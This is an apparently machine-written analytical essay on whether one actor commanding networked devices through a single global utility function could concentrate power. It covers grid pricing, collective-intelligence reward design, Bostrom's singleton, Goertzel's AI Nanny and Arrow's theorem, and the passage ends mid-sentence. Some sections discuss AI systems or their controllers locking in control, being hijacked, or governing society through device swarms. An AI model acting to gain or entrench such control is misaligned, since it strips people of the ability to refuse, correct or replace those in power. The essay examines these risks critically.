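# A Single Global Utility Function Run Through Centrally Controlled Devices, and the Risk of Concentrated Power

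## The argument and its premises

Phones, cars, thermostats, power equipment and software agents increasingly take instructions over a network, often from the company that made or runs them. Since the 1940s, writers on automation have asked what would happen if one party controlled many such systems and used them all toward a single goal. Some hoped for a fairer and better-run society, while others expected a new kind of dictatorship.

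The idea combines a concept from economics with one from control engineering. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A global utility function scores the state of a whole society or the world, and all controlled devices act to raise that score. The top-level actor is the person, group, company, state or AI system that sets this function and can change it. "Device" here means any networked machine or software agent that senses, decides or acts, and that someone can change or command remotely.

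### Heating a city

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature somebody chose, called the set-point, and turns the heating on or off. It then measures again as the room warms or cools. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a closed loop. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) applies the same scheme to whole societies, with scores and rewards in place of the heating.

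Suppose that a city's heating operator connects every thermostat to one control room. The sensors and heaters stay where they were, but the control room now decides when to turn the heaters on. It also sets the target temperature for each flat, which the residents used to choose.

To decide for a hundred thousand flats at once, the operator needs some way to compare one pattern of warmth with another, and a utility function supplies it. *Semi-Distributed Demand Response Solutions for Smart Homes* (2017) contains a version for household electricity:

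$$\max \sum_{t}\sum_{h}\sum_{a} U_{ht}^{a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h}\sum_{a} X_{ht}^{a} \leq C(t) \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $U_{ht}^{a}$ is the benefit that appliance $a$ in home $h$ yields in period $t$, $X_{ht}^{a}$ is the power it receives, and $C(t)$ is the total power available to all homes. Other constraints keep each appliance either off or between its minimum and maximum power. A central computer can solve the problem if every home sends it full information about its appliances and their utility functions. It then sets how much power each home may use. The researchers used this scheme as a benchmark for a partly decentralised method and did not propose building it.

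The formula counts every home's benefit equally, but an operator could choose otherwise. Suppose that one evening the city has three kilowatts for two homes, A and B, and each could use two. Home A gains 10 points from its first kilowatt and 6 from its second. Home B gains 9 and then 4. The highest possible total is 25, with two kilowatts for A and one for B. If the operator decides that B's points count double, the highest total becomes 36, and the third kilowatt goes to B instead. Changing that one number leaves A's residents colder. Such numbers are called the weights of an objective, and they set how much each person or goal counts.

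The operator also has to measure benefit, and will probably settle for a sensor reading, such as the temperature in the hallway. That reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want. A draughty bedroom can stay cold even when the hallway is at the target temperature.

The control room can carry out its plan by telling each heater what to do. It can also use incentives, changing the price of heat hour by hour and letting each household respond. Cristianini and Scantamburlo draw much the same distinction between two designs for social machines, their term for systems in which people and equipment perform a task together. Participants on an assembly line follow instructions, while those in an auction pursue their own ends under rules that direct their combined actions toward the system's goal. An incentive system can therefore be under central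 control without giving anyone orders, and its participants may not even know they are part of it. In one case the two researchers cite, 5,000 people playing a guessing game could label more than 400 million images in a month without setting out to label anything.

### The five premises

Extend the heating operator's position to everything else that takes commands, and the argument runs as follows.

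1. Most consequential devices can take commands remotely.
2. One actor can gain that command.
3. An actor can write down an objective for society and divide it among the devices.
4. The centre can know enough and compute enough to pursue the objective.
5. People cannot refuse the system or leave it.

Therefore, whoever sets the objective governs.

These premises are a reconstruction. A limited search found no earlier text that states the argument in terms of a global utility function and devices, although engineers working on groups of software agents already used the phrase "world utility function", as in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. The closest match is the work of Cristianini and Scantamburlo, who observe that any scheme of automatic incentives needs a powerful intermediary to collect data on individuals and compute their scores, and that whoever sets the rules for the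 calculation "has the power to steer the social group". They were writing mainly about scoring people, however, and the claim about commanding machines comes from other authors.

The argument is less of a single chain than the numbering suggests. A written objective and a capable centre affect whether the system would achieve what its author intends, but power over people requires less. An operator with a very poor model of the city can still cut off the heat to a district that votes the wrong way, provided that it controls the heaters and the district has no other source of warmth. Even if society is far too complicated to optimise, the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that somebody would govern badly.

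Whoever sets the objective "governs" only in the sense of fixing what the system rewards, and the results may still surprise them. In the systems Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe, collective behaviour emerges from the interaction of many participants, and the designers do not determine it in advance. Their example is credit scoring, which may have begun as a way to streamline bank decisions and came to regulate how consumers behave.

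People mostly buy connected devices by choice, but they may still be unable to leave the system later. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that as a system covers more people, those outside it lose more, until no individual can leave without a significant loss. They call this gravitational pull, and ask whether a business could do without the internet. A law can also prevent people from leaving, as in Estonia, where every citizen must hold the identity card that gives access to public services. However, no single actor sets an objective for everything online, so showing that people cannot leave a system supports the fifth premise but gives little support to the second.

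### Three dangers

Suppose all five premises hold. A well-meaning top-level actor may still specify the wrong objective. The heating operator, for example, maximises hallway temperature while the bedrooms grow damp. Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the example of university rankings, which were meant to make institutions more accountable but led universities to hire "ranking managers" and manipulate internal rules to raise their scores. In Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, the physicist and sociologist Dirk Helbing and eight other scholars offered a more speculative example, in which health insurers hand out fitness bracelets to reduce heart disease, but the extra exercise might lead to more hip operations. A mistaken objective does lasting harm when the people who notice the mistake cannot make the centre correct it.

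An objective that serves its author is a different problem, because the system does exactly what the author wants. For example, Home B's points might count double because the operator's supporters live there. More accurate sensors and faster computers would make this worse. Helbing and his co-authors described an electoral case, in which a government uses personalised messages to nudge undecided voters toward itself. Outsiders would struggle to detect this manipulation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that persuasive AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could let small groups make their control over society permanent. In this report, concentration of power means that a few people can decide for many, and the many cannot refuse, correct or remove them. Lock-in means that nobody can any longer replace those in power or their objective.

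The remaining danger is that someone other than the builder takes control of the centre. Nine scholars writing in Scientific American expected criminals, terrorists or extremists to take control of such tools sooner or later. They reasoned that hackers had already broken into almost all companies and institutions, including the Pentagon. But breaking into a system is not the same as controlling it, so this evidence doesn't fully support the prediction. Control can also change hands without a crime, as when a buyer acquires the operating company or an election brings in people the founders would never have trusted. A coup could also put such people in charge. The founders' good intentions don't prevent any of this, because the system can stay in use after they lose control of it.

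Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. An override that lets the operator fix a bad objective overnight would also be a target for intruders. If the founders seal the objective so that nobody can tamper with it, they also lock in any mistakes they made or privileges they gave themselves.

### The world, a state, a company

In the full global case, one actor commands most of the consequential devices on Earth. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The actor in the global case would need something like those powers, because without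 them a rival could build its own devices or cut the connections.

A singleton need not control people's devices or hold its members to one utility function. A democratic world republic would count as a singleton, and so might a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. The republic's inhabitants could pursue separate goals, as citizens of a liberal state do.

Bostrom also thinks that a singleton could be good. It could end arms races, which independent powers may be unable to stop, and it could prevent a single state or elite with a decisive technological lead from harming everyone else. His main worry is about recovery from failure. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and more successful neighbours give reformers a model. None of this operates in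 a bad singleton. (A good one, he adds, might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the hazard.)

Most experience comes from partial cases, in which a state or a company commands many devices within its own reach. According to Cristianini and Scantamburlo, the ride-hailing company Uber used software to coordinate nearly two million drivers, and on some of its services drivers whose rating fell below 4.6 stars out of 5 could lose access to the app. That is serious power over someone's livelihood, but a driver may find other work, and the company has competitors and operates under laws it did not write. A national government can cut off more alternatives than a company can, but other states remain outside its control. These partial cases can show how central command works and how it affects people, but not that many such systems would ever merge into one.

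### From cybernetics to algorithmic regulation

The wish to regulate society like a machine is older than the computer. The American Society for Cybernetics notes that the first writers to use the word "cybernetics", among them the physicist André-Marie Ampère in the 1830s, applied it to the regulation of society, over a century before the mathematician Norbert Wiener made it famous. Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published in 1948, presented feedback as a principle common to animals and machines. A political reading followed within weeks. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, describes a review of the book by a Dominican priest, Father Dubarle, in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, under a headline that means "toward the governing machine". In the translation that *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* reproduces, Dubarle imagined a time when such a machine would replace the inadequate minds and institutions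 of politics, and left open whether this would be for better or worse.

In the preface to a later edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the automata the first edition had barely forecast now existed, and that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon".

Bostrom's singleton was global in scale but did not include the devices. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) combined the two in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, where he asked whether an AI guardian might be humanity's best path to a singularity (a runaway advance in technology and intelligence) that respected human values. The entry *Nanny AI* on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, lists the parts he suggested, including a mildly superhuman AI, a global surveillance network tied to it, and final control of all robots. Of these early texts, Goertzel's comes closest to premises 1 and 2 in their full global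 form, and he favoured the idea.

In *Google as God?*, Helbing (2013) asked why anyone should object if a computer, company or government takes decisions for people, as long as it acts in their interest. He responded by asking who would decide how to use these tools. He rejected the "benevolent dictator" equipped with mass data, partly because he thought no amount of computing could optimise a society in real time. He also objected that people who always did what a super-intelligent institution thought right would resemble children who always obey their parents, and would never learn to decide for themselves. This objection would hold even if the computing worked. Helbing asserted that benevolent central control had "always failed in the past", but the short, polemical essay gives no historical cases.

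Helbing and eight colleagues expanded the warning into a "digital manifesto", published in German in 2015 and in English as Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017), *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*. They describe a data-empowered "wise king" who might steer citizens toward desired outcomes without involving them in democratic decisions, and they claim that nobody can determine the best goal function for a society. In the English version, which appeared in Scientific American, they argue that complexity dooms attempts to optimise opinion, but also that whoever controls the technology can win elections. Both can be true, because winning an election takes far less knowledge than optimising a society. Their main example, that China was giving every citizen a score on a one-dimensional scale, has held up less well. Two years later Cristianini and Scantamburlo found that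 the plans for the national system contained no score, only lists to which officials could add a person or not. Some local trials did use points. In Suining county, residents began with 1,000 and lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction. Officials there dropped the accompanying A-to-D classes after state media criticised them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier focused on hardware rather than scores in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2016. He compared networked sensors to eyes and ears, machines that act on the world to hands and feet, and the computing between them to a brain. He expected the resulting "world-sized robot" to be mostly benign, but also to bring profits to the people who control its components, enable totalitarian governments and give hackers new powers. He thought corporations and governments would control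 large parts of it and ordinary people small parts, so its behaviour would come from millions of tiny goals rather than a single mind. He therefore accepted something close to the first premise but doubted the second.

By 2019 the idea also had a friendlier name, "algorithmic regulation", which the publisher Tim O'Reilly had proposed in 2013. He meant that governments should define clear outcomes, measure them in real time and adjust the rules accordingly. Cristianini and Scantamburlo took the proposal seriously and concluded that its building blocks already existed, mostly in business. They thought an open, full deployment was unlikely in Europe. They worried more about gradual adoption, in which an identity system or a professional rating starts as a voluntary convenience, is linked to other databases, and becomes compulsory in practice without anyone having voted for it.

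### Chen's case for machine rule

Some of the reasons for wanting such a system are good. In *Machine Ruling*, Chen (2015) proposes that connected machines take over management and government for the long-term prosperity and happiness of humanity. Chen argues that machines have no greed, fear or selfishness and can draw on far more information than any official. A human manager can supervise at most some tens of people, so governments need layers of hierarchy. A large enough computing system could deal with everybody directly, which Chen expects to remove the discrimination and abuse that intermediate officials bring. Machines can also copy their memories, so experience would not be lost when the people who gained it die.

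Chen's design applies the heating example to a whole society. Phones, cameras and sensors send data to a network of data centres. Software agents there make policy for fields such as environmental protection, and others organise the projects that carry it out, such as the manufacture of electric vehicles. Every person and every object also has its own agent. The system sends commands to objects and schedules to people, whose personal agents track and supervise them to make sure they comply. A checking program compares each plan with an "ethics/goals module" and can correct or shut down any agent that departs from the module. This module serves as a global utility function, although Chen does not require it to assign numbers to outcomes.

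Chen's point about impartiality is a strong one against officials who take bribes or apply a rule differently to their friends, but it does not help when the rule itself is unequal. If home B's points count double, an incorruptible machine will count them double every time. Chen lists how to realise and evolve "correct" ethics and goals among the challenges still to solve, yet he expected machine ruling to enter daily life gradually over the following five to twenty years. In his plan, people fill in the module and create the first agents, after which the system manages the agents itself. He does not say which people would do this, or how anyone else could later change what they had written.

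## Control theory: how one objective can steer many devices

Chen's network would control devices by direct command, whereas the heating operator could also steer households through prices. For a simple problem, the two methods give exactly the same result.

### Three homes and nine kilowatts

Suppose that three homes share a power line that can carry 9 kilowatts (kW). A home that uses $x$ kW gets a benefit, in points, of

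$$a x - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

where $a$ is 7 for the first home, 5 for the second and 3 for the third. The second term makes each further kilowatt worth less than the one before. If power were free and unlimited, the homes would use 7, 5 and 3 kW, or 15 in all.

Under direct command, the centre collects the three values of $a$ and finds the division of power with the highest total benefit. At that division, a little more power must be worth the same in every home, because otherwise the centre could raise the total by moving some from one home to another. A little more power is worth $a - x$ points per kilowatt, so $7 - x_1$, $5 - x_2$ and $3 - x_3$ must be equal while the three amounts add up to 9. The solution is 5, 3 and 1 kW, where extra power is worth 2 points per kilowatt in every home. The centre then sends each home its quota.

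To steer by incentives, the centre announces a price $p$ per kilowatt, in the same points. Each home keeps using power until a little more is worth exactly what it costs, which happens at $a - p$ (or at zero, if the price is higher than $a$). The centre doesn't need to know anyone's $a$. It watches total demand and corrects the price in proportion to the excess:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + 0.2 \times (\text{demand} - 9)$$

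At a price of 0, demand is 15 kW, which is 6 kW too much, so the price rises to 1.2. Demand then falls to 11.4 kW and the price rises to 1.68, then to 1.872, and continues toward 2. Each round closes 60% of the remaining gap. At a price of 2, the homes use 5, 3 and 1 kW, just as they would have under orders. With a step size of 0.7 instead of 0.2, the price overshoots and ends up swinging between 0.75 and 3.375 indefinitely.

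The methods give different results when the centre is missing information. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of slides on the economist Martin Weitzman's comparison of the two, argues that the choice matters because of uncertainty and imperfect information. Suppose somebody in the first home falls ill and its $a$ rises to 9 without the centre's knowledge. Fixed quotas keep the line safe, but the first home stays at 5 kW even though extra power is now worth twice as much there as in the other homes. If the centre had fixed the price at 2, the first home would take 7 kW and overload the line by 2 kW. A centre that keeps adjusting the price avoids both problems, and the homes settle at about 6.3, 2.3 and 0.3 kW.

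With the original figures, halving the third home's weight in the objective changes the best division of power, because a little more power there now counts for only half of $3 - x_3$. The centre can achieve the new division by charging the first two homes 1.5 and the third home 3.

| Home | $a$ | Price, equal weights | Power | Price, third home halved | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 2 | 5 kW | 1.5 | 5.5 kW |
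| Second | 5 | 2 | 3 kW | 1.5 | 3.5 kW |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 1 kW | 3 | 0 kW |

The third home's controller followed the same rule as before, which gave zero at the new price, so the device switched off without anyone ordering it to. The three homes' combined benefit fell from 35.5 to 34.75 points. By the centre's measure, which halves the third home's points, the change looks like an improvement, because the old division scores 34.25 and the new one 34.75. Whether the third home should count for less is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

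To do this, the centre had to charge different homes different prices. If every home faces the same price and the line carries 9 kW, the homes get 5, 3 and 1 kW whatever weights the centre prefers. A rule requiring one price for all would therefore give the third home some protection. The centre could get around the rule by lowering the limit to 6 kW, which raises the common price to 3 and cuts the third home off again. But the first two homes would then each lose a kilowatt too and have a reason to complain.

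### Giving each device its own goal

The three homes already had preferences, but engineers who build a system of machines from scratch have to decide what each machine should pursue. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center made this the central problem of a field they called collective intelligence. They studied programs, called agents, that each learn by trial and error to increase a number called a private utility, $g$. A world utility, $G$, rates the whole history of the system and corresponds to the global utility function of the previous section. The designer must choose the private utilities so that agents pursuing them also produce a high $G$.

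An obvious approach is to divide $G$ among the agents. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $y\,e^{-y/6}$ points, which is highest at six visitors because an emptier bar is dull and a fuller one is crowded. $G$ is the total value of all the nights. When they split each night's value evenly among its visitors, the agents spread out to about 24 a night, four times the ideal. $G$ averaged 3.25 a week, compared with 13.05 under a better reward.

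Even division fails because a visitor to a crowded night lowers everyone else's share, but its reward depends only on its own share. The researchers also ran a version in which only one night had any value. Each agent gained something by coming that night and nothing by coming on another, so they all had reason to come at once, and the value they were dividing shrank. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, and it happened even though the private utilities added up exactly to $G$.

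Wolpert and colleagues therefore required something stricter, which they called being "factored". Take two histories, $z$ and $z'$, that follow from starting points differing only in one agent. The system is factored if, for every agent and every such pair,

$$g(z) \geq g(z') \quad \Leftrightarrow \quad G(z) \geq G(z')$$

If only one agent changes and its private utility rises, $G$ can't fall. The condition doesn't cover two agents changing at the same time. It also allows an agent to make others worse off by their own private measures, as long as $G$ improves.

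The simplest factored system gives every agent $G$ itself as its private utility. This works in a small team, but in a large one each agent's own effect disappears among the effects of all the others, and it learns very slowly. Wolpert and his colleagues' solution was the "wonderful life" utility:

$$\text{WLU}(z) = G(z) - G(z \text{ with the agent's contribution removed})$$

The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. To remove an agent's contribution, the designer sets the agent's actions, and everything they affect, to a fixed value such as zero. This utility is factored because its second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's behaviour alters its private utility and $G$ by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of what the other agents do, which gives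 the agent a clearer signal of its own effect.

In the bar, six visitors make a night worth about 2.21 points and seven make it worth 2.18. If the points are divided evenly, the seventh visitor receives 0.31 and so has a reason to come. Its wonderful life utility is about −0.03, so under that measure it does better by staying away. The price of 2 in the three-home example worked similarly, charging each home for the benefit that its extra power would have brought the others.

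Agents with the wonderful life reward quickly reached the best possible score. Agents that received $G$ as their reward took 1,250 weeks to reach it with one valuable night, five times as long, and 6,500 weeks with seven equally valuable nights, over thirty times as long. The wonderful life reward also needs less communication, because an agent only has to know how many others came on its own night.

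In the winning arrangement, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 all came on the seventh, which was then worth almost nothing. This kind of arrangement maximizes $G$ when there are far more visitors than good places. If the agents had been people, 36 would have enjoyed their evening because the other 132 were crowded into a bad one. Spreading the agents evenly across the nights produced a terrible total, but everyone got the same small share of it. The method raises whatever $G$ the designer supplies, and this $G$ gave no weight to how the benefits were spread.

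Badly chosen private utilities cause similar problems in networks. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six drivers who have two equally good routes between towns. When they split evenly, each driver has a cost of 83 units. Adding a low-cost link between the routes would cut a lone driver's cost from 61 units to 31. But when all six look for their own lowest-cost path, the link draws extra traffic onto the stretches that congest most easily. Each driver's cost rises to 92, so they would all be better off ignoring the link. This is Braess' paradox, and it can also occur when routers send each packet along its own lowest-cost path.

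A central manager could forbid the link, but Wolpert and Tumer thought such managers can make a system brittle and hard to scale. Tolls are another remedy, which the researchers treat as a special case of giving each agent a new goal. In their simulations of networks with five to eighteen routers, cheapest-path routing cost up to 32% more than routing based on an approximate wonderful life utility, which almost always avoided the paradox.

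The learning program behind these results was very crude, so the researchers let a second program with full knowledge of the network's loads make some of the routing choices. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how often it did so, and was 0.5 for the main results. Without this help, the learners did about as badly as shortest-path routing on one network and worse on another. The simulations therefore support the choice of goal more strongly than the claim that simple devices could reach it using only local information.

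Researchers now use the same idea to train teams of AI agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit when training language models, calls such methods difference rewards. They compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if one agent had taken a default action instead. This can take a lot of computation when each agent produces long texts, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out. The comparison can also be misleading. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each examine one region of a scan and another combines their findings. When the researchers removed one regional agent's findings and had the combining agent write the report again, the change in quality depended partly on how well the combining agent handled an unfamiliar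 gap. Wolpert's version avoids the rerun by only recalculating $G$, but the designer then needs a formula for $G$, and nobody has one for a good radiology report or a good society.

### A central objective with scattered computing

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 survey of the field, defines a collective intelligence as a system of agents with little or no central communication or control and a world utility provided from outside. A centre may still broadcast one signal to every agent, but the definition largely rules out a centre that treats each agent differently, as the electricity operator did when it charged the third home double.

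A system can spread its computing over millions of devices while one party decides what all of it is for, so distributing the hardware does not by itself distribute power. The proof for the wonderful life utility holds for any $G$. If a new owner replaced $G$ with $-G$, the same method would produce private utilities that reward each agent for lowering the original $G$, and the processors could stay where they are.

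Wolpert and Tumer also explain why machines are easier to steer than people. They write that an economy has no world utility of its own, although an outsider can declare one, such as average gross domestic product. Lawmakers pursuing that goal have to work with the preferences people already hold, for example by punishing monopolies. Road tolls are limited in the same way, because drivers' preferences are fairly inflexible. The designer of artificial agents can work with their entire "psychology" and doesn't need auctions or similar arrangements to get honest answers from them. A family that dislikes the price of heat can pay it anyway or protest, but if the company that runs its thermostat rewrites the device's private utility, the thermostat will pursue the new one. Energy companies have already overridden thermostats by simpler means.

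Google's internal networks have a similar division of labour. *Jupiter Rising* (Ong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes five generations of data-centre networks and the move to centralised control. Engineers configure the network's layout centrally, and each switch then works out where to forward its own traffic. Google owns all the switches, so nobody's freedom is at stake. If the devices belonged to other people, it would matter who was allowed to change the configuration and whether the owners could refuse.

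### Electricity grids with and without a centre

Grid engineers have designed systems of both kinds. In *Steering a heterogeneous set of devices in a Smart Grid*, Molderink, Bakker and Smit of the University of Twente in the Netherlands describe each appliance by a cost function, which relates the price of energy to how much the appliance will use. A controller can add these functions together, first for each house and then for a group of houses, to get a single function for the group. It then finds the price at which supply matches demand and sends that price to the devices, and each device's function determines what the device does. The calculation stays manageable because the controller doesn't need the details of each freezer or battery.

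Molderink and colleagues give the example of a freezer and a fan. Below a price of 1,000 both run, between 1,000 and 1,100 only the freezer runs, and above 1,100 both are off. With one price for both devices, the controller can't run the fan while the freezer is off unless the freezer's temperature changes, which changes its cost function. They present this as a drawback to weigh against simplicity. The limit has an advantage for households, because a controller that can send only one price has fewer ways to single anyone out.

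Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization asked whether the electricity grid needs central control. According to the Max Planck Society's *A smart grid*, electricity suppliers had assumed that they would have to collect everyone's consumption data and coordinate demand themselves. The physicist Benjamin Schäfer objected that a hacker who broke into the control centre could shut down the whole supply. He also thought it unclear how suppliers would protect the data. A central system would also be costly, because it needs a vast communications network to connect millions of meters.

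His group's alternative uses a signal that the grid already carries. Alternating current in Europe oscillates at 50 hertz and may deviate from that by at most 0.2 hertz. The frequency drops slightly when power runs short and rises when there is too much. A smart meter can measure this on the spot and turn appliances down or up accordingly. The frequency plays the same role as the price in the three-home example, but nobody has to announce it, and nobody can send one household a different frequency from its neighbours.

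Schäfer worried that slow appliances might spoil the scheme, because a cooling unit can't react within milliseconds. In the group's mathematical model, however, some delay helped. Small fluctuations often cancel out within seconds, so the meters work best if they average the frequency over a few seconds before acting. *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control* (2015) likewise finds that stability depends on a long enough averaging period. The design also needs enough meters and appliances to be active at any time. Marc Timme, who led the group, claimed only that a smart grid without central control is "possible in principle", and a model can't support a much stronger claim.

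Somebody still has to decide how strongly each meter responds. In *How Decentral Smart Grid Control limits non-Gaussian power grid frequency fluctuations* (2021), customers react to a price that depends on the local frequency. The strength of the control is the slope that links price to frequency, multiplied by the customer's sensitivity to price. If one district had a steeper slope than the rest, its homes would give up more power in every shortage, much as the third home did, and this would continue without anyone running a control room.

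Gabriela Hug, a power systems researcher, notes that solar installations in Germany control their voltage by following standard curves set in advance. She suggests that engineers could learn better curves from data and offline simulations, and that the devices could then follow them without a coordinator. Whoever draws the curves before installation would then make the important decision. That person would have less influence than someone who sets a live price, because a published standard applies to everyone and takes time to change. But if the manufacturer can replace the curves overnight with a software update, it holds much of the power that a control room would have had.

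Hug doubts that the centre will disappear, because she considers the power system too complex and important to run without some central monitoring and control. *Steady-State Optimal Frequency Control for Lossy Power Grids with Distributed Communication* (2019) gives a technical reason for caution. Earlier controllers that steered the grid by real-time prices assumed that power lines had no losses, so in practice a grid operator would still have had to restore the frequency.

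### Device swarms run from data centres

Unlike the Max Planck group, Stanford's Platform Lab, founded in 2015, wanted more central control. It set out to build what it called Big Control, software in large data centres that would manage swarms of devices. *2017 Winter Review* (Ousterhout, 2017) lists the intended sizes as more than a million self-driving cars in a morning commute, over 10,000 drones in a distribution centre, and over 1,000 drones in a disaster area. John Ousterhout, the lab's faculty director, also had refrigerators and thermostats in mind, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty launches the Platform Lab to manage autonomous tech* (2017).

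Stanford Engineering's *Who will control the swarm?* gives the lab's reasons for central control. Programs are easier to write when the data from all the devices arrives in one place, because a single car or drone has little information about the rest of the world. A data centre has far more computing power and larger datasets, so it can coordinate devices in more sophisticated ways and use machine learning to improve. The devices can stay fairly simple, and the operator can adopt better technology by upgrading the centre instead of refitting or replacing every vehicle. Ousterhout's slides add, without explanation, that central control would be "more robust". Schäfer's point about hackers suggests the opposite, at least for deliberate attacks.

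Even this plan left some decisions to the devices. Ousterhout estimated that a car would wait about a tenth of a second for a reply from a data centre, which is too long when the car in front stops suddenly. His slides therefore divide control into layers. A drone corrects its balance a thousand times a second, drones adjust their formation ten times a second, and decisions about which area to map come once a second. Because the slowest loop determines where the drone goes, a device can make the great majority of its own decisions without choosing its purpose.

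The lab also planned to let operators describe what they wanted in a high-level language, which software would turn into commands for each device. This comes close to the third premise of the argument, in which an actor writes down an objective and divides it among the devices, although here the objective would cover one job, such as searching a disaster zone. In early 2017 the lab had a five-year plan ending in a demonstration, and according to Stanford Engineering, much of the necessary infrastructure did not exist yet.

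The division of labour can work in a smaller system. *HiveMind* (2020) describes a control platform that its developers tried on 16 drones. It runs the heavy computing on a central cluster and leaves obstacle avoidance to the drones, which reduces network traffic. The developers accept that central control usually gives better results and that distributed control copes better with large numbers of devices, and they designed the platform to get some of both advantages. Whether a centre could know and compute enough to control a million cars is a separate problem.

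*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) offers newer evidence from coding tasks given to teams of up to five AI agents. The median team worked 1.36 times as fast as the baseline when tasks were assigned beforehand, but only 0.88 times as fast when agents claimed tasks for themselves. The paper also lists the usual drawbacks of a central coordinator, including communication bottlenecks and the danger that everything stops if the coordinator fails.

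Central assignment is not the best approach for every task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations of AI agents, some with a central coordinator and some without, and found that performance suffered when the form of coordination didn't suit the task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how much a central planner left to the agents below it, and found that the best balance depended on the kind of task. On this evidence, a top-level actor that issued every command itself would do some jobs badly. It could avoid much of this loss by delegating more where that works better, without giving up its objective.

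## Theorems and arguments: can one objective speak for everyone?

A centre can delegate almost every decision about means and still need an overall objective. An actor who wants to serve a population rather than just command it would base that objective on people's preferences. Several theorems from economics show how far preferences can determine the objective and where somebody has to add their own judgement.

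### What rankings can't supply

Suppose three districts rank three heating plans from best to worst. North ranks them A, B, C, East ranks them B, C, A, and South ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on the plans in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can express this result, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

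The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose which of the three plans wins. If the first vote is A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is C against A, C wins and then loses to B.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting method would not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he looked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into one ranking for society. His conditions for such a procedure, in their modern form, are as follows.

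- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society's ranking agrees.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences society's ranking always follows.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Writing down a fixed objective without consulting anyone also fails, because everyone might prefer something else.

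Arrow called the person in the fourth condition a dictator, a technical term that has little to do with control. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three in which one member always copies the vote of whoever sits next to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he decides nothing. A top-level actor might command every device in the city and still follow the majority on every question.

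Relaxing the conditions helps in some cases. If residents are choosing one temperature for a building, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite, majority voting settles on the middle resident's favourite. But heating plans usually differ in more ways than temperature. Relaxing the demand for a full ranking works less well. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if society's indifference no longer has to be consistent, while Arrow's other conditions stay, there will be a group whose members each hold a veto.

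Arrow's procedures also use no information about how strongly people feel. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to neoclassical economics and treats the theorem as showing how much is lost by accepting it. The economist Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include comparisons of how strongly different people feel. Suppose the three districts can score the plans from 0 to 10.

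| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| East | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| South | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 13 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone and B wins. Adding scores also respects unanimity, and a district's opinion of C has no effect on the comparison between A and B. But the totals are meaningful only if a point in South is worth the same as a point in North. If South's points count double, C wins with 23. Giving everyone the same scale doesn't solve this, because a resident with a mild preference then has as much influence as one whose health depends on the heating. Residents who understand the system also have a reason to exaggerate.

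Arrow's theorem means that, under his conditions, rankings alone can't supply a global utility function. Such a function is still possible, but somebody has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's.

### Harsanyi's case for adding people up

The best argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns choices under risk and makes three assumptions. Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. A planner who ranks prospects for society does the same. And whenever every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility function has the form

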